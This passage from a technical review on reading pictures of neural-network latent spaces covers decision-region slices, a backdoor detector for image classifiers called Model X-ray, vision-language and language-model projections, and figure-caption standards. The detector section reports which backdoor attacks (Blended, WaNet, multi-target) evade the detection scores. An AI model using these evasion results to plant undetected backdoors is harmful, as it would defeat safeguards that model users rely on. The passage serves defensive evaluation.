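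Another set of slices unexpectedly showed that when 20% of the training labels were wrong, ResNets of a certain intermediate width had class regions broken into many fragments. These networks were just large enough to fit most of the training data, and their test error was at its peak. Counting the regions on 1,000 planes per network confirmed a sharp peak in fragmentation. The count also revealed a smaller peak in networks trained on correct labels, even though their test error showed no peak.

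Somepalli and colleagues considered two explanations for the peak in test error. Wrong regions around the mislabelled images might be spoiling nearby predictions, or the boundaries might be unstable everywhere. They measured the distance to the boundary in random directions from 5,000 images. As networks grew wider than the critical size, test error fell, but the regions around mislabelled images got larger, which counts against the first explanation. The researchers had first seen the pattern in the slices, then used these measurements to test it against an alternative. More recent work by Li and colleagues, described earlier, supports counting regions to compare fully trained networks.

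### Turning slices into a test for tampering

*Model X-ray* builds on the same planes to detect backdoors. Slices of tampered networks suggested two signs: the classes of the three clean images covered less of the plane, and the attacker's target class covered much more, sometimes 80% to 90% of it. The paper turned each sign into a score. One is simply the share of the plane covered by the classes of the three images. The other is the Rényi entropy of the area shares $p_1, \dots, p_n$,

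$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\log \sum_{m=1}^{n} p_m^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 10,$$

which is low when one class dominates. With natural logarithms, shares of 40%, 30% and 30% score 1.01, while shares of 90%, 5% and 5% score 0.12.

The method needs only 60 clean images and the predicted class at each point of 20 planes. The paper tested it on four combinations of data set and network. Each combination had 20 clean models and 140 tampered ones, and the tampered models covered seven attacks. The table gives the average AUROC, the chance that the method rates a random tampered model as more suspicious than a random clean one.

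| Data set | Entropy score | Area score | Best of three other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.890 | 0.892 | 0.863 |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 0.985 | 0.978 | 0.890 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.911 | 0.980 | 0.874 |
| ImageNet-10 | 0.879 | 0.944 | 0.872 |

The lead on CIFAR-10 is too small to mean much, since each attack involves only 20 tampered and 20 clean models. The area score's lead on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-10 is more convincing.

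The failures show the limits of the original observation. The entropy score did not detect an attack called Blended, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. With WaNet, which warps images slightly, the three clean classes covered more of the plane than in clean models, the opposite of what was expected. When the backdoor had ten target classes instead of one, the entropy score's AUROC fell to 0.423, which is worse than guessing.

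The slices extend far beyond the three images, so many of their points resemble no real photograph. This would seriously weaken an argument about how the network treats photographs. It matters less for a detector, because tests on models known to be clean or tampered with show directly how well the score works. The proposed cause of the signs found in the slices, a shortcut to the target class, remains less certain than the score's performance.

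### Rays in a vision-language model

Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav (2025), in *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling*, used puzzles to study models that take both images and text. Each puzzle had six images that followed a rule, such as a person jumping on a motorcycle, six that broke it and one to classify. They trained models either with only the usual objective of predicting the next token or with an added contrastive term, which pulls an image's embedding towards the mean of its own category and away from the other.

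Vompa and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the images that followed each rule and drew Isomaps of these averages with increasing neighbourhood sizes. With the usual objective, the map lost its structure as the neighbourhoods grew. With the contrastive term, it kept distinct arms, which they call rays and interpret as concepts that correspond to straight directions.

Changing the neighbourhood size was a sensible check, because rays that persist as the neighbourhoods grow are less likely to be products of a sparse graph. The other training method also served as a control. But the colours show distance from the centre, so they would change smoothly along any ray, whether or not it corresponded to a concept. A stronger test would fit a line to each ray in the full space and compare the fit with that of rays found among random points of similar spread.

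Measurements in the full space support a simpler claim, that the contrastive term improves the separation between the two categories. Vompa and colleagues classified each image by the nearer of the two category means. For a model called Phi, this was correct 74.8% of the time after ordinary training and 93.8% with the contrastive term. The term trains the model to separate the categories in this way, and two compact clusters without rays would also produce this result. The Isomap plot therefore illustrates an improvement that was measured separately, and the rays are still a hypothesis.

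Vompa and colleagues link the new geometry to better generalisation. Phi's accuracy on Winoground, a test of matching captions to images, was 18.3% after ordinary training and 29.3% with the contrastive term. But its accuracy fell from 67.6% to 54.5% on multiple-choice questions made from the motorcycle-style puzzles. They acknowledge that the geometry may not suit other tasks.

### Projections as illustrations of language models

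A language model is also a classifier, and its classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. Several recent papers plot language model activations, mainly to illustrate results obtained in other ways.

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) argues that related languages form a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle or tetrahedron, and offers flat projections as evidence. The randomly chosen tokens in the background are a useful control because they show whether the language clusters stand out from ordinary vocabulary. But flat projections are weak evidence for a simplex, and the paper also judges how similar languages are by distances that depend on the angle of view.

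*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that the activations of several older language models vary in about 15 to 22 dimensions. Its projections show clusters, but the estimate comes from a separate calculation, and a two-dimensional projection could not have provided it.

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) found in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* that the token embeddings of different models have similar arrangements. They used this similarity to transfer steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour, between models with different numbers of dimensions. A successful transfer is better evidence of shared geometry than two similar-looking maps.

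### Hypotheses and stories

The best argument for exploratory pictures is that they can reveal things nobody has thought to test. Test error did not show that class regions break into fragments, and *Model X-ray* could measure the shrinking regions only after someone had seen them. Drawing 20 slices also takes minutes, and a wrong hypothesis does little harm if the next step is a measurement.

The argument against using the pictures this way is that any map contains something to explain. With 360 possible triples, some class will appear between two others, and people who know the class names can usually find a reason for it. Foxes between dogs and cats sounds plausible, but so would foxes between dogs and wolves. Words such as "ray" and "path" add to the problem because they describe a shape on the page as if it were a mechanism in the network.

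Both arguments are sound, and they apply to different stages of the work. Exploration needs no fixed settings or pass marks, as long as its results are treated as hypotheses and tested on other data. The danger is greatest when a paper presents an exploratory picture as evidence, because readers can't see how many other pictures were examined.

### What a figure caption must state

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* sets a good example by disclosing in its appendix that two parameters were chosen by visual inspection, that the colour scales differ between panels, and that the plots for Gemma 2 2B omit the strongest pattern. Readers need this kind of information to judge any picture of a latent space.

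Every caption should give:

- the network, the training run, the layer, and whether the embeddings come from before or after the activation function
- the software version, since Vompa and colleagues traced one model's apparent failure, a score of 50% on a two-way choice, to an older library
- the number of examples per class, how they were chosen, and whether the network saw them in training
- whether colours show true or predicted classes, and whether panels share a colour scale
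- any points, classes or axes left out
- which settings were fixed in advance, and how many other pictures were drawn
- the number that measures the same claim in the full latent space, with the result of at least one control

For an Isomap, the caption should add:

- the distance measure, any rescaling of the embeddings, and the value of $K$ or $\epsilon$
- the number of separate pieces in the graph before any repair
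- the residual variance in the dimensions shown

For a slice, it should add:

- the starting point and how the directions were chosen
- the scale of each axis and, if the axes are displacements, their lengths and the angle between them
- the exact distance from the central example to the nearest decision boundary, or the shortest distance found by a search, and the class on the other side
- how typical the slice is, such as where its distance to the boundary falls among those of 100 randomly chosen examples
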